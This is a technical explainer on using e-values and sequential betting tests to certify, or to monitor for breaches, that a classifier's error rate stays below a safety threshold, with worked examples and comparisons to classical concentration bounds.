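# Using e-values and anytime-valid tests to certify that a classifier's error stays below a safety threshold

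## Error rates, safety thresholds and the two hypotheses one can test

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a retinal photograph "disease" or "no disease", or a chatbot's reply "harmful" or "harmless". All classifiers make mistakes, and where those mistakes do harm, somebody must decide how many are tolerable and then find out whether a given model stays within that limit. Nobody can check every input a model will ever receive, so testers must use statistics to judge the model from a sample of inputs whose correct labels are known.

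One family of methods uses e-values to certify that a classifier's error stays below a safety threshold. An e-value measures the evidence against a specific hypothesis, and the tester can update it with each new labelled sample and read it at any time. A safety threshold gives two opposite hypotheses to test, and the choice between them determines what a result can prove.

### Loss, error rate and threshold

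A loss is a score between 0 and 1 for a single prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Other tasks call for graded losses. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) discusses programs that outline lesions in medical scans. The loss for such a program could be the fraction of lesion tissue it misses.

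The error rate, also called the risk, is the expected loss over the population of inputs from which the tester draws samples. If X is a random input from that population, Y its true label, f the classifier and ℓ the loss, then the error rate is

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

For the 0-1 loss, R is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly drawn input wrong. The tester cannot observe R, only the average loss over n samples, (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n, which for the 0-1 loss is the share of errors. Over many repeated samples this share averages out to R, but in any one sample it may be well above or below R. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, therefore treat reliability as a property of the deployed system and its data distribution, not of a finite dataset.

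An error rate therefore means little unless one specifies the population. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease in primary care clinics, whereas an almost identical program had detected 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference to a more demanding reference standard, photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours' training, and less selective recruitment of patients. Both figures may well be right for their own populations and definitions of an error.

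The safety threshold, θ, is the highest error rate that the people responsible will accept. They should set it before they see the test data, because otherwise a developer could change it so that the model passes. The running example uses θ = 5%.

### What an observed rate proves

Suppose that a tester labels 100 random inputs and finds 3 errors. The observed rate is 3%, comfortably under the threshold, and it is tempting to stop there. Consider, though, a model whose true error rate is exactly 5%. The number of errors it makes in 100 independent samples follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k errors is

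C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) counts the ways to choose which k samples are the errors. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0.6%, 3.1%, 8.1% and 14.0%. A model right at the limit thus makes 3 errors or fewer about 26% of the time. Even a model at 6%, which is over the limit, does so 14% of the time, and a model at 8% manages it in nearly 4% of samples.

The same observed error rate is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% makes 6 or fewer errors in 200 samples about 12% of the time, 15 or fewer in 500 about 2% of the time, and 30 or fewer in 1,000 about 0.1% of the time. These cutoffs all correspond to an observed rate of 3%, so a percentage reported without its sample size is poor evidence.

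Abràmoff and colleagues discussed their targets with the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand. The program was to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2%, which beats the target, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below 85%. The program missed 25 of 198 diseased patients. If those patients are treated as a simple random sample, a program with a true miss rate of 15% would miss 25 or fewer about one time in five. Among patients without the disease, the program cleared 90.7%, and the whole interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, is above the target. The trial also set out inferiority hypotheses in advance and reports ruling them out, so it did not rely on point estimates alone. Still, the evidence that the true rate exceeds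 the target is much stronger for clearance than for detection.

### Two opposite null hypotheses

To turn such calculations into a decision, statisticians use a null hypothesis. This is a statement that the tester takes as the starting point and gives up only when the data would be improbable if it were true. Giving it up is called rejecting it. Sometimes the tester will reject a null hypothesis that is in fact true, and the level of the test, α, is the largest probability of this mistake that the tester accepts. Here α is also 5%; the two fives have nothing to do with each other. (Letters vary in the literature. Farzaneh and Simeone, for example, write α for the threshold and δ for the level.)

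A test bounds only the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. If the tester fails to reject, the null hypothesis may be true, or there may have been too little data. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines which mistaken conclusion the test limits.

In a *breach test*, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is at most θ. The tester presumes that the model is acceptable and looks for evidence that it is not. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) uses this setup to monitor a deployed model. The null hypothesis there is that the expected loss stays at or below a safety threshold, and a rejection triggers an alarm. The level α bounds the probability of a false alarm, which is a rejection when the model is within the limit.

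In a *certification test*, the null hypothesis is that the error rate is at least θ. The tester presumes the model is unsafe, and a rejection is evidence that the error rate is below θ. α bounds the probability of a false certificate, which is a certificate given to a model whose error rate is at least θ. Xu and colleagues use this null hypothesis. Farzaneh and Simeone use essentially the same one, and in their work rejecting it amounts to certifying a model's settings. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on language models, calls the hypothesis "unsafe" and the resulting theorem "No false certification".

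With 100 samples and a single look at the result, the two tests require very different error counts. The breach test rejects at the 5% level only if the model makes at least 10 errors. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% makes 10 or more errors about 2.8% of the time, but 9 or more about 6.3% of the time, which exceeds the 5% limit. The certification test rejects only if the model makes at most 1 error, because a model at exactly 5% makes 1 or fewer 3.7% of the time and 2 or fewer about 12% of the time. If the model makes 3 errors, neither test rejects, so the result neither certifies the model nor raises an alarm.

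A model whose true error rate is 8%, well over the limit, makes fewer than 10 errors in a 100-sample breach test, and so raises no alarm, about 72% of the time. Treating the absence of an alarm as proof of safety would therefore be wrong for this model in most trials. The certification test would pass it only about 0.2% of the time, but that strictness also makes safe models harder to certify. A model with a true error rate of 3% passes with 100 samples only about 19% of the time, so the tester will usually have to collect more labels to show that its error rate is below the limit.

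| | Breach test | Certification test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | error rate ≤ θ | error rate ≥ θ |
| Rejection is evidence that | the model is above the threshold | the model is below the threshold |
| Mistake that α bounds | false alarm | false certificate |
| Mistake that α does not bound | a missed breach | a withheld certificate |
| Effect of too few samples | bad models escape notice | good models go without a certificate |

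### Who should carry the burden of proof

People in other fields faced this choice long before machine learning researchers did. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), part of a US manual for radiation surveys of contaminated sites, describes both options. In Scenario A, the surveyor presumes that residual radioactivity exceeds the limit for releasing the site; in Scenario B, that it does not. For problems of regulatory compliance, health or ecological risk, the manual recommends taking as the null hypothesis whatever would be true if the worse mistake occurred. Releasing a contaminated site is worse than holding back a clean one, so surveyors usually presume that the site is contaminated. The manual compares this to a jury trial in which the defendant is presumed guilty until proven innocent.

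Its discussion of sample size also applies to classifiers. If the surveyor takes too few measurements, clean sites fail under a presumption of contamination, and contaminated sites may pass under a presumption of cleanliness. The operator of a clean site therefore benefits from a thorough survey in the first case. In the second, the regulator benefits from one and must monitor its design, so EPA requires a calculation after a Scenario B survey to confirm that it was large enough to have caught a violation.

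Suppose a developer submits only 10 labelled samples to test a classifier against a 5% error limit. At the 5% significance level, the breach test rejects only if the classifier makes at least 3 errors. A classifier with a 10% error rate, twice the limit, makes that many only about 7% of the time, so the developer has an incentive to test as little as possible. The certification test removes this incentive because 10 samples are never enough for a certificate. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 5% would get all 10 right 60% of the time. Certification requires at least 59 samples, even if the classifier makes no errors.

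Biologists reached a similar view of field trials. In the usual trial of a genetically modified crop, the null hypothesis is that the crop affects other organisms no more than its conventional counterpart does. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* points out that this makes it hard to control the mistake of most concern, which is inferring no impact where there is one. It recommends considering an equivalence test, sometimes called a "proof of safety", whose null hypothesis is that there is a difference, which the experimenter has to disprove. Anyone who wants to show that the crop is safe then has to run large, well-replicated experiments. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* makes the same switch for pesticides, because people often took a trial's failure to prove an effect to mean that there was none.

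The breach test is still useful once a model is in service and there is already good reason to think it acceptable. A false alarm may then lead the operator to withdraw or retrain a sound model, and repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the monitor, so the operator will want a bound on false alarms. A regulator deciding whether to admit the model, or a hospital deciding whether to buy it, will want a bound on false certificates. It is a mistake to present a breach test's failure to reject as a pass on a certification test.

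### Running both tests at once

A tester can run the two tests side by side on the same labelled samples. The result is *certified* if the certification test rejects, *breached* if the breach test rejects, and *undecided* as long as neither has. If the tester looks once, after 100 samples, 0 or 1 error means certified, 2 to 9 means undecided, and 10 or more means breached. Sequential testing lets the tester collect more data after an undecided result without invalidating the error bounds.

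If a model's true error rate is above or below θ, running both tests still keeps the risk of a wrong verdict to at most 5%, because only one of the two verdicts can be wrong. That verdict is "certified" if the rate is above θ and "breached" if it is below, and the corresponding test limits its probability to 5%.

If a model's error rate is exactly θ, both null hypotheses are true, since "at least 5%" and "at most 5%" both include 5%, and a rejection by either test is a mistake. The probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at most 10%. With the 100 samples above, the total is about 6.5%, so the tests reach no decision on such a model more than 93% of the time. Even with unlimited data, tests that remain valid however long they run have at least a 90% chance of never reaching a decision.

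Whether an error rate exactly at the threshold counts as safe is partly a convention. Xu and colleagues deliberately include equality in the hypothesis that a test must reject to certify a model, whereas the EPA counts a site exactly at the limit as compliant. The choice hardly matters in practice, because no finite sample can distinguish 5% from 5.001%. Among models that should not be certified, the one exactly at the threshold is the most likely to pass by luck, so a test that limits its chance of passing to 5% does the same for every worse model.

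Models close to the threshold are expensive to test because they require many labelled samples. Farzaneh and Simeone show that, for a standard test of an average loss, the evidence that a model lies below the threshold by a gap ε strengthens with nε², where n is the number of samples. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about four. A tester with a limited budget for labels will sooner or later have to stop with a model undecided, so someone must settle the burden of proof in advance by deciding whether an undecided model may be used. If it may, the overall procedure treats models as safe by default, whatever the certification test requires.

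### Where the threshold comes from

Statistics can't determine whether 5% is the right limit. One way to choose a limit is to start with the harm that errors cause. If a chatbot filter handles 10,000 replies a day, an error rate of 5% means about 500 wrong decisions a day. If the people responsible can accept only 100, the threshold should be 1%. Some errors do more harm than others, so they often need separate losses and thresholds. Where people now do the work, their error rate is another natural reference. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists detected between 33% and 73% of the cases that a reading centre would find.

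No sample can certify that an error rate is below a threshold of zero, because an error rate cannot be negative. EPA faces the same difficulty with sites that must show no added radioactivity, and this is the only situation in which the manual expressly calls it appropriate to presume that a site is clean.

In other cases, a standard or a regulator sets the threshold. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) governs the certification of fingerprint, face and similar recognition systems. At two of its levels, a system must reject its rightful user less than 5% of the time, while the laboratory limit for accepting an impostor is 0.01%. The limit for impostors is 500 times lower, presumably because accepting one is a security failure, whereas rejecting the rightful user is a nuisance.

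The 5% requirement also has the form of a certification test. It applies to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, not the observed rate, so the vendor has to show that the true rate is low. An 80% interval leaves 20% outside it. If that is split equally between the two ends, a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass up to about one time in ten, which is more lenient than the 5% test level used here. Even so, the observed rate must be well under the limit. If each of 245 people, the minimum at those levels, contributed one independent attempt, the system could pass with at most 7 rejections, or 2.9%. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim much lower than the stated requirement so that they don't fail by bad luck.

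A third approach sets the threshold at the model's baseline error rate plus a margin. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use it for deployed models. Their null hypothesis is that the error rate on new data exceeds the baseline rate on the original data by no more than a tolerance ε, so this is a breach test with θ equal to the baseline plus ε. An advantage is that the test ignores changes in the inputs that don't harm the model's performance. They mention a fixed limit as an easy alternative, such as a warning when accuracy drops below 80% instead of when it drops 5% below the training accuracy.

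A relative limit bounds only deterioration, so the operator must already know that the model was acceptable to begin with. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a relative limit in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, and state that their baseline data come from conditions in which the model is known to perform satisfactorily. Suppose the operator's only evidence about the baseline is the 3 errors in 100 samples, and the operator adds a margin of 2 percentage points to set the limit at 5%. If the true baseline error was 6%, the limit in force is really 8%, and a monitor that raises no alarm while the model errs on 7.5% of inputs is working as designed.

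The baseline error rate is an estimate, so a monitor that controls false alarms has to allow for the true baseline being higher. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a lower bound on the current error rate with an upper bound on the baseline, plus the tolerance. For a baseline of 3% measured on 1,000 samples, the simplest bound they consider (Hoeffding's inequality, at a failure probability of 2.5%) gives an upper bound of 7.3%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm then sounds only once the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 9.3%. Tighter bounds, which they recommend for losses that vary little, lower this figure but cannot remove the allowance. An operator who needs the model's error rate to stay below 5% therefore does better to fix θ at 5%, obtain a certificate against that threshold before deployment, and run a breach test against the same threshold afterwards.

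## How an e-value for a mean is built

The examples so far used tests that count the errors in a sample of fixed size and look at the count once. An e-value can do the same job. For a given null hypothesis, it is a number e, computed from the data, that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

e ≥ 0 and E[e] ≤ 1.

The second condition must hold for every distribution of the data that the null hypothesis allows.

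We can read an e-value as the payout of a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor pays 1 for a ticket that returns e. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket returns at most 1 on average. A return of 20 would then be remarkably lucky, so seeing one makes it more plausible that the null hypothesis is false.

### Why an e-value of 20 rejects at the 5% level

The tester rejects the null hypothesis at level α when e reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 5%. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose it is true and e reaches 1/α with probability p. Because e is never negative, its expected value is at least p/α. An e-value's expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, so p ≤ α. For example, if e reached 20 in 6% of tests of a true null hypothesis, its mean would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

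The more familiar p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed, so small p-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that if e is an e-value, 1/e is always a valid p-value, but 1/p is not in general an e-value. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it typically is under a true null hypothesis, 1/p has an infinite expected value. Converting p to an e-value therefore requires shrinking 1/p considerably, commonly to 1/(2√p). This turns a p-value of 5% into an e-value of only 2.2, and p must fall to 0.0625% for the e-value to reach 20.

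E-values are easy to combine. The product of e-values from independent samples is again an e-value, because the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Multiplying independent p-values does not generally give a valid p-value. For example, two p-values of 20% multiply to 4%, but if the null hypothesis is true, the product of two independent p-values is 4% or lower about 17% of the time.

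### The factor for a single sample

For a certification test, where the null hypothesis is that the error rate R is at least θ, a single labelled sample with loss L gives the e-value

1 + λ(θ − L), with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − θ).

The betting fraction λ sets how far the result moves the value from 1. A loss below the threshold makes the value greater than 1, and a loss above the threshold makes it less than 1.

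The expected value of L is R, so the expected value of the factor is 1 + λ(θ − R). Under the null hypothesis, θ − R is at most zero and λ is not negative, so this expected value is at most 1. The factor is smallest when L = 1, where it equals 1 − λ(1 − θ). This is nonnegative exactly when λ is at most 1/(1 − θ), which is about 1.053 for θ = 5%.

A breach test reverses the sign. Its null hypothesis is that R is at most θ, and its factor is

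1 + λ(L − θ), with λ between 0 and 1/θ.

The expected value is now 1 + λ(R − θ), again at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The factor is smallest when the loss is 0, where it equals 1 − λθ, so λ can go up to 1/θ, or 20. The two ranges for λ differ so much because a correct answer is only 0.05 below the threshold and an error is 0.95 above it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) write both factors as one formula, in which λ may be positive or negative, in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

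The derivation assumes only that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The tester need not know its variance or the shape of its distribution, and the loss may be graded, like the fraction of a lesion that a program misses. The limits are essential because a loss above 1 can make the certification factor negative, and an e-value cannot be negative. With λ = 0.632, for example, a loss of 3 would give a factor of −0.86. If the losses run from 0 to some other known maximum, the tester can first divide both the losses and the threshold by that maximum.

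### From factors to wealth

The tester multiplies the factors together as the labels arrive. Starting from 1, the wealth after n samples in a certification test is

Wₙ = (1 + λ₁(θ − L₁)) × (1 + λ₂(θ − L₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(θ − Lₙ)).

The betting fraction λₜ may change from sample to sample if it is predictable, meaning that the tester chooses it from the earlier losses before seeing Lₜ. Given the past, the expected wealth after sample t is the previous wealth times 1 + λₜ(θ − R), a factor that is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Since the wealth starts at 1, its expected value under the null after any fixed number of samples is at most 1, so it is an e-value. Ville's inequality, which strengthens Markov's, shows that under the null the wealth has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α.

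A tester who could choose λ after seeing each loss could certify any model. The tester would set λ to 1.053 for every correct answer and to 0 for every error. The wealth would then never fall, and it would reach 20 after 59 correct answers, however many errors the model made.

As long as λ is predictable and within its limits, a bad choice of λ cannot raise the risk of a false certificate above α. It can only slow the test or prevent it from ever certifying a good model. Testers can therefore choose λ for speed alone.

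### With 0-1 losses the factor is a likelihood ratio

Suppose the tester expects the true error rate to be q, which is below θ. The likelihood ratio, a classical measure of evidence, divides the probability of the observed result under error rate q by its probability under error rate θ. For one sample, the ratio is q/θ after an error and (1 − q)/(1 − θ) after a correct answer.

The certification factor takes the value 1 − λ(1 − θ) after an error and 1 + λθ after a correct answer. Setting the first of these equal to q/θ and solving for λ gives

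λ = (θ − q) / (θ(1 − θ)).

With this λ the second value is 1 + (θ − q)/(1 − θ), which equals (1 − q)/(1 − θ), as it should. Every permitted λ corresponds to some error rate q between 0 and θ. A small λ corresponds to an error rate just below θ, and the largest λ to an error rate of 0.

If the true error rate really is q, this is also the best bet in the sense that matters over many samples. Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and over a long test the logarithm of the wealth per sample approaches its expected value. This is the growth rate,

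g(λ) = (1 − q) ln(1 + λθ) + q ln(1 − λ(1 − θ)).

Its derivative is zero where (1 − q)θ/(1 + λθ) = q(1 − θ)/(1 − λ(1 − θ)). Multiplying out leaves θ − q = λθ(1 − θ), the same λ as before. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly bet, after John Kelly, who proposed in 1956 that one should maximise the expected logarithm of one's capital. At the best λ the growth rate is

q ln(q/θ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − θ)),

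which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error rates, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart.

### A 2% model against a 5% threshold

Take θ = 5% and a model whose true error rate is 2%. The best betting fraction is 0.03/(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.632. Each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95 = 1.0316, and each error multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The growth rate is

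0.98 × ln 1.0316 + 0.02 × ln 0.4 = 0.0121.

To certify the model at the 5% level, the wealth must reach 20, so its natural logarithm must reach 2.996. At 0.0121 per sample, this takes about 247 samples. The average over many repetitions of the test is also close to 247, because the wealth can overshoot 20 by no more than the gain from one correct answer, which is less than three samples' growth.

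Individual tests vary widely around that average. A model that makes no errors passes after 97 samples, and each error cancels the gain from 29 or 30 correct answers. The 3 errors in 100 samples from the earlier example leave a wealth of 1.3, barely more than the tester started with. The corresponding p-value is 1/1.3, or 77%, which is even weaker evidence than the 26% from the exact binomial calculation.

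The breach test works the same way with the signs reversed. For a model with a true error rate of 8%, the best λ is again 0.632. Each error multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.968. The growth rate is 0.0081, so an alarm takes about 371 samples. The true error rate is 3 percentage points from the threshold in both cases, but outcomes vary more from sample to sample when the error rate is 8%, which makes the gap harder to detect.

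Graded losses do not slow the certification test. The logarithm is concave, so the log of the factor for a loss between 0 and 1 lies on or above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and 1. Among all losses with a mean of 2%, the growth rate at a given λ is therefore lowest for the 0-1 loss. Arnold and Clerico (2026), in *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable*, prove that the λ derived above gives the best guaranteed growth rate over all bounded losses with a given mean. The test needs the fewest samples when the loss never varies. A program that always missed 2% of the lesion would need 160 samples with λ = 0.632, and 97 with the largest λ allowed.

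### What the boldest bet costs

With λ at its upper limit of 1.053, each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95. After 59 correct answers in a row, the wealth is 20.6 and the model passes. The exact binomial test requires the same minimum of 59, because its p-value is 0.95⁵⁹, the reciprocal of the e-value 1/0.95⁵⁹.

A single error, however, multiplies the wealth by zero. No number of correct answers can then restore it, so the test ends without a certificate. A model with a 2% error rate gets through 59 samples without an error only 30% of the time, so this bet fails to certify an acceptable model in 70% of tests.

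*Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026), a paper on trials in which each patient either responds to a treatment or does not, explains why the Kelly bet avoids ruin. The Kelly bet maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the bet cannot leave any chance of losing everything under the alternative it is designed for. That suits a tester who wants to be able to continue indefinitely. A tester with exactly 59 labels and no prospect of more has no use for leftover wealth, so the boldest bet makes sense.

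### What happens if the tester guesses wrong

The best λ depends on the true error rate, which the tester does not know. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess when the threshold is 5%. Its last column uses λ = 0.632 throughout, which is the best choice when the true error rate is 2%.

| True error rate | Best λ | Growth rate at best λ | Samples to reach 20 at best λ | Samples to reach 20 at λ = 0.632 |
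|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.842 | 0.0247 | 121 | 139 |
| 2% | 0.632 | 0.0121 | 247 | 247 |
| 3% | 0.421 | 0.0049 | 613 | 1,122 |
| 4% | 0.211 | 0.0011 | 2,659 | wealth shrinks |

Betting too cautiously costs some time, as the first row shows. Betting too boldly is worse. At λ = 0.632 the growth rate turns negative once the true error rate exceeds about 3.3%. A model at 4% is within the limit, yet its wealth drifts towards zero, and more labels only make matters worse. (The jump from 613 samples to 2,659 in the fourth column is the earlier rule that halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.)

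One answer is to choose the single λ with the smallest regret. Arnold and Clerico compare the growth rate of each fixed bet with that of the best bet for the distribution that produced the data, and choose the λ whose worst shortfall is smallest. For a tester who knows only that the model's error rate is below 5%, their formula gives λ = 0.663, the best bet for an error rate of about 1.85%. The shortfall is then never more than 0.019 per sample. This guarantee is of limited use for borderline models, because 0.019 is much more than 0.0011, the best possible growth rate for a model with a 4% error rate. With λ = 0.663, the e-value for such a model would still tend to shrink. If the tester instead maximizes the growth guaranteed for every model below 5%, the answer is λ = 0, which means not betting, because the best possible growth rate falls to zero as the error rate approaches 5%.

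A tester who cares only about models with error rates of 2% or less can fix λ = 0.632 and accept that some models with error rates between 2% and 5% will not be certified. Other testers need to adjust the bet as data arrive.

### Learning the bet from earlier samples

The direct approach is to estimate the error rate from the losses seen so far and plug it into the formula for λ. This is valid because the estimate uses only earlier data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas study a more general method called GRAPA, which sets λₜ to the value that would have made the e-value largest on samples 1 to t − 1. For 0-1 losses, this means using the past share of errors as q.

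Without modification, the method fails almost immediately. If the first answer is correct, the observed error rate is 0%, so the formula gives the largest possible bet, and the first error reduces the wealth to zero. Testers commonly use two remedies, often together.

One option is to start the estimate above zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a smoothed average for several of their bets, (½ + total loss)/(n + 1) after n samples. With this estimate, a tester would place no certification bet on the first ten samples, because even with no errors the estimate would still be at or above the 5% threshold. After 40 correct answers the estimate is 1.2%, and an error on the next sample would cut the wealth to 24% of its value, a large loss but one the tester can recover from.

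The other is to cap the bet λ at c/(1 − θ), so that no single sample can reduce the wealth by more than a fraction c. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest c = ½ or ¾. Once a tester's estimate of the error rate has settled at 2%, c = ¾ has no effect, while c = ½ lowers λ from 0.632 to 0.526 and raises the expected number of samples only from 247 to 258.

For graded losses, finding the best past λ means solving an equation numerically at every step. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas offer a shortcut, aGRAPA, which sets λ to

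(θ − m) / (v + (θ − m)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far, and then applies the cap. The bet grows when the average loss is far below the threshold and when the losses vary little. The shortcut relies on the wealth changing only slightly with each sample, though, and for rare errors this is untrue. For a 2% model it gives λ = 1.46, well over the legal limit of 1.053, so the cap alone decides the bet. With c = ¾ the tester then bets 0.789 and needs about 293 samples.

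Another of their rules, LBOW, maximises a lower bound on the wealth. For a certification test it adds (1 − θ)(θ − m) to the denominator, which lowers λ to 0.612. The expected number of samples is then practically the same as with the ideal bet. LBOW is therefore a better choice than aGRAPA for a tester who wants a simple formula at the error rates that matter in safety testing. The two rules perform similarly in the simulations that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report, but those use symmetric data with a mean of one half.

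If the tester can get only 300 labels, the aim changes again, to maximizing the chance that the wealth reaches 20 by the 300th sample. Growth beyond 20 has no value in this case. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives a betting rule for this setting from the most powerful test for normally distributed data. The tester stakes a larger fraction of the wealth when the wealth is far below the target and a smaller fraction when it is close.

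### Averaging over many bets

Instead of estimating λ, the tester can try every value at once. Imagine splitting the initial wealth of 1 among many bettors, each of whom sticks to one constant λ throughout. The tester's wealth is the total of theirs, or in general

W̄ₙ = ∫ Wₙ(λ) dF(λ),

where Wₙ(λ) is the wealth from betting λ every time, and F is a distribution over the permitted values that the tester fixes in advance. Each Wₙ(λ) has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so their average does too. Thomas Cover introduced this scheme for investing in shares under the name of the universal portfolio. Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, apply it to bounded means and trace its history.

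The average looks like a different kind of object from a single bettor's product, but it is the same thing. Dividing the average wealth after sample t by the average wealth before it gives

W̄ₜ / W̄ₜ₋₁ = 1 + λ̄ₜ(θ − Lₜ), where λ̄ₜ = ∫ λ Wₜ₋₁(λ) dF(λ) / W̄ₜ₋₁.

So λ̄ₜ is the average of all the constant bets, weighted by the wealth each has earned so far, and it depends only on earlier data. When we multiply these ratios from t = 1 to n, the intermediate wealths cancel, leaving W̄ₙ. The mixture is therefore equivalent to a single bettor whose predictable bet shifts towards the constant bets that have earned the most. With F uniform from 0 to 1.053, the first bet is 0.526, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.5%.

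How much does the tester lose by not knowing the best λ from the start? Let λ* be the constant bet that turns out, in hindsight, to have earned the most. Any bet that lies a fraction s of the way from λ* to some other permitted bet has factors at least (1 − s) times those of λ*, because the other bet's factors are never negative. After n samples its wealth is at least (1 − s)ⁿ times that of λ*. Under the uniform distribution, the bets within a fraction s of λ* in this sense make up a share s of the total, so the average wealth is at least

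Wₙ(λ*) × ∫₀¹ (1 − s)ⁿ ds = Wₙ(λ*) / (n + 1).

The logarithm of the mixture's wealth trails that of the best constant bet by at most ln(n + 1). The gap per sample tends to zero as n grows, so the mixture's growth rate approaches that of the best constant bet, whatever the true error rate. A model with a 4% error rate will therefore eventually pass, even though betting λ = 0.632 on it would drive the wealth toward zero.

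For 0-1 losses the integral is easy to compute. The next table shows how many samples, including errors, the uniform mixture and the fixed bet of 0.632 each need for their wealth to be at least 20.

| Errors so far | Fixed bet, λ = 0.632 | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 88 |
| 1 | 127 | 134 |
| 2 | 158 | 174 |
| 3 | 188 | 210 |
| 4 | 219 | 244 |
| 5 | 249 | 277 |

With no errors the mixture is faster, because its largest bets have earned the most. With 5 errors it needs 28 more samples (about 11%) than a tester who had correctly guessed a 2% error rate. At 277 samples, the best constant bet in hindsight would have a wealth of about 50, compared with 20 for the mixture. This ratio of 2.5 is far below the 278 that the general bound allows.

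A tester can replace the integral with an average over a grid of about 20 values of λ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend slowly adding values as the data accumulate, so that the grid still has values close to the best bet. For a certification test, all the values must be positive, because a negative λ would bet that the model is *worse* than the threshold, and that bet could have a positive expected gain under the null hypothesis.

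Researchers disagree about whether to choose bets by mixture or by rule of thumb. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas defended their heuristic bets by arguing that bounds like ln(n + 1) tend to be loose in practice. Orabona and Jun call the move away from bets with a regret guarantee a step back. They argue that testers need not rely on the loose general bound, because they can compute the universal portfolio's wealth, or a tight lower bound on it, from the data. Part of the dispute is about computing time, which matters for a confidence interval because it can require a separate game against each of, say, a thousand candidate means. A certification test has one threshold and therefore one game, so computing time is hardly an objection to using a mixture. A mixture seems the safer default for a tester with no firm idea of the error rate, and a fixed bet seems better for one with good earlier data.

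### How betting compares with older bounds

Before betting methods became popular, most guarantees for bounded losses came from Hoeffding's inequality. It too yields an e-value, which for a certification test is

exp(ηn(θ − R̂) − η²n/8),

where R̂ is the average loss over n samples and η is a positive number chosen in advance. Its growth rate is η(θ − R) − η²/8. The best η is 4(θ − R), which gives a growth rate of 2(θ − R)². For the 2% model this is 0.0018, so certification takes about 1,664 samples, nearly seven times as many as with the best bet.

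Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. The 0-1 loss of a model with a 2% error rate has a variance of about 0.02. Classifiers good enough to be worth certifying nearly always have low error rates and therefore small variances, so Hoeffding's inequality is most conservative for them.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that this weakness is general. For any factor of Hoeffding's exponential form, there is a linear factor, 1 plus a multiple of the difference between the loss and the threshold, that is at least as large for every loss from 0 to 1. This holds as long as the multiple stays within the limits that keep wealth nonnegative. In their two-sided confidence intervals, it does so once the sample size reaches 40 ln(2/α), or 148 samples at the 5% level. From then on, a suitable betting interval always lies inside Hoeffding's.

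Empirical Bernstein bounds are a stronger alternative to betting than Hoeffding's bound because they estimate the variance from the data. Maurer and Pontil's one-sided version would certify a model with an observed error rate of 2% after about 600 samples. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build an empirical Bernstein e-value that the tester can update with each sample. With the ideal setting for a 2% model, it needs about 254 samples, 7 more than the best bet. In this example, most of the improvement over Hoeffding comes from adapting to the variance, and betting adds a little more.

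The simulations in the paper cover discrete and continuous data with high and low variance. The betting intervals were the narrowest overall in each setting. Their advantage was small for data like fair coin tosses and large for skewed data with little variation. Each curve averages only five random draws, so the smaller differences between methods are weak evidence. The large differences agree with the theory.

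### Why no other form of e-value does better

Clerico (2024) proves, in *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation*, that no other function of the loss makes evidence accumulate faster than factors of the form 1 + λ(θ − L). When the null hypothesis is that the mean equals a given value, for any e-value based on one bounded observation, some factor of this form is at least as large at every possible loss. No factor of this form exceeds another everywhere, so none is superfluous.

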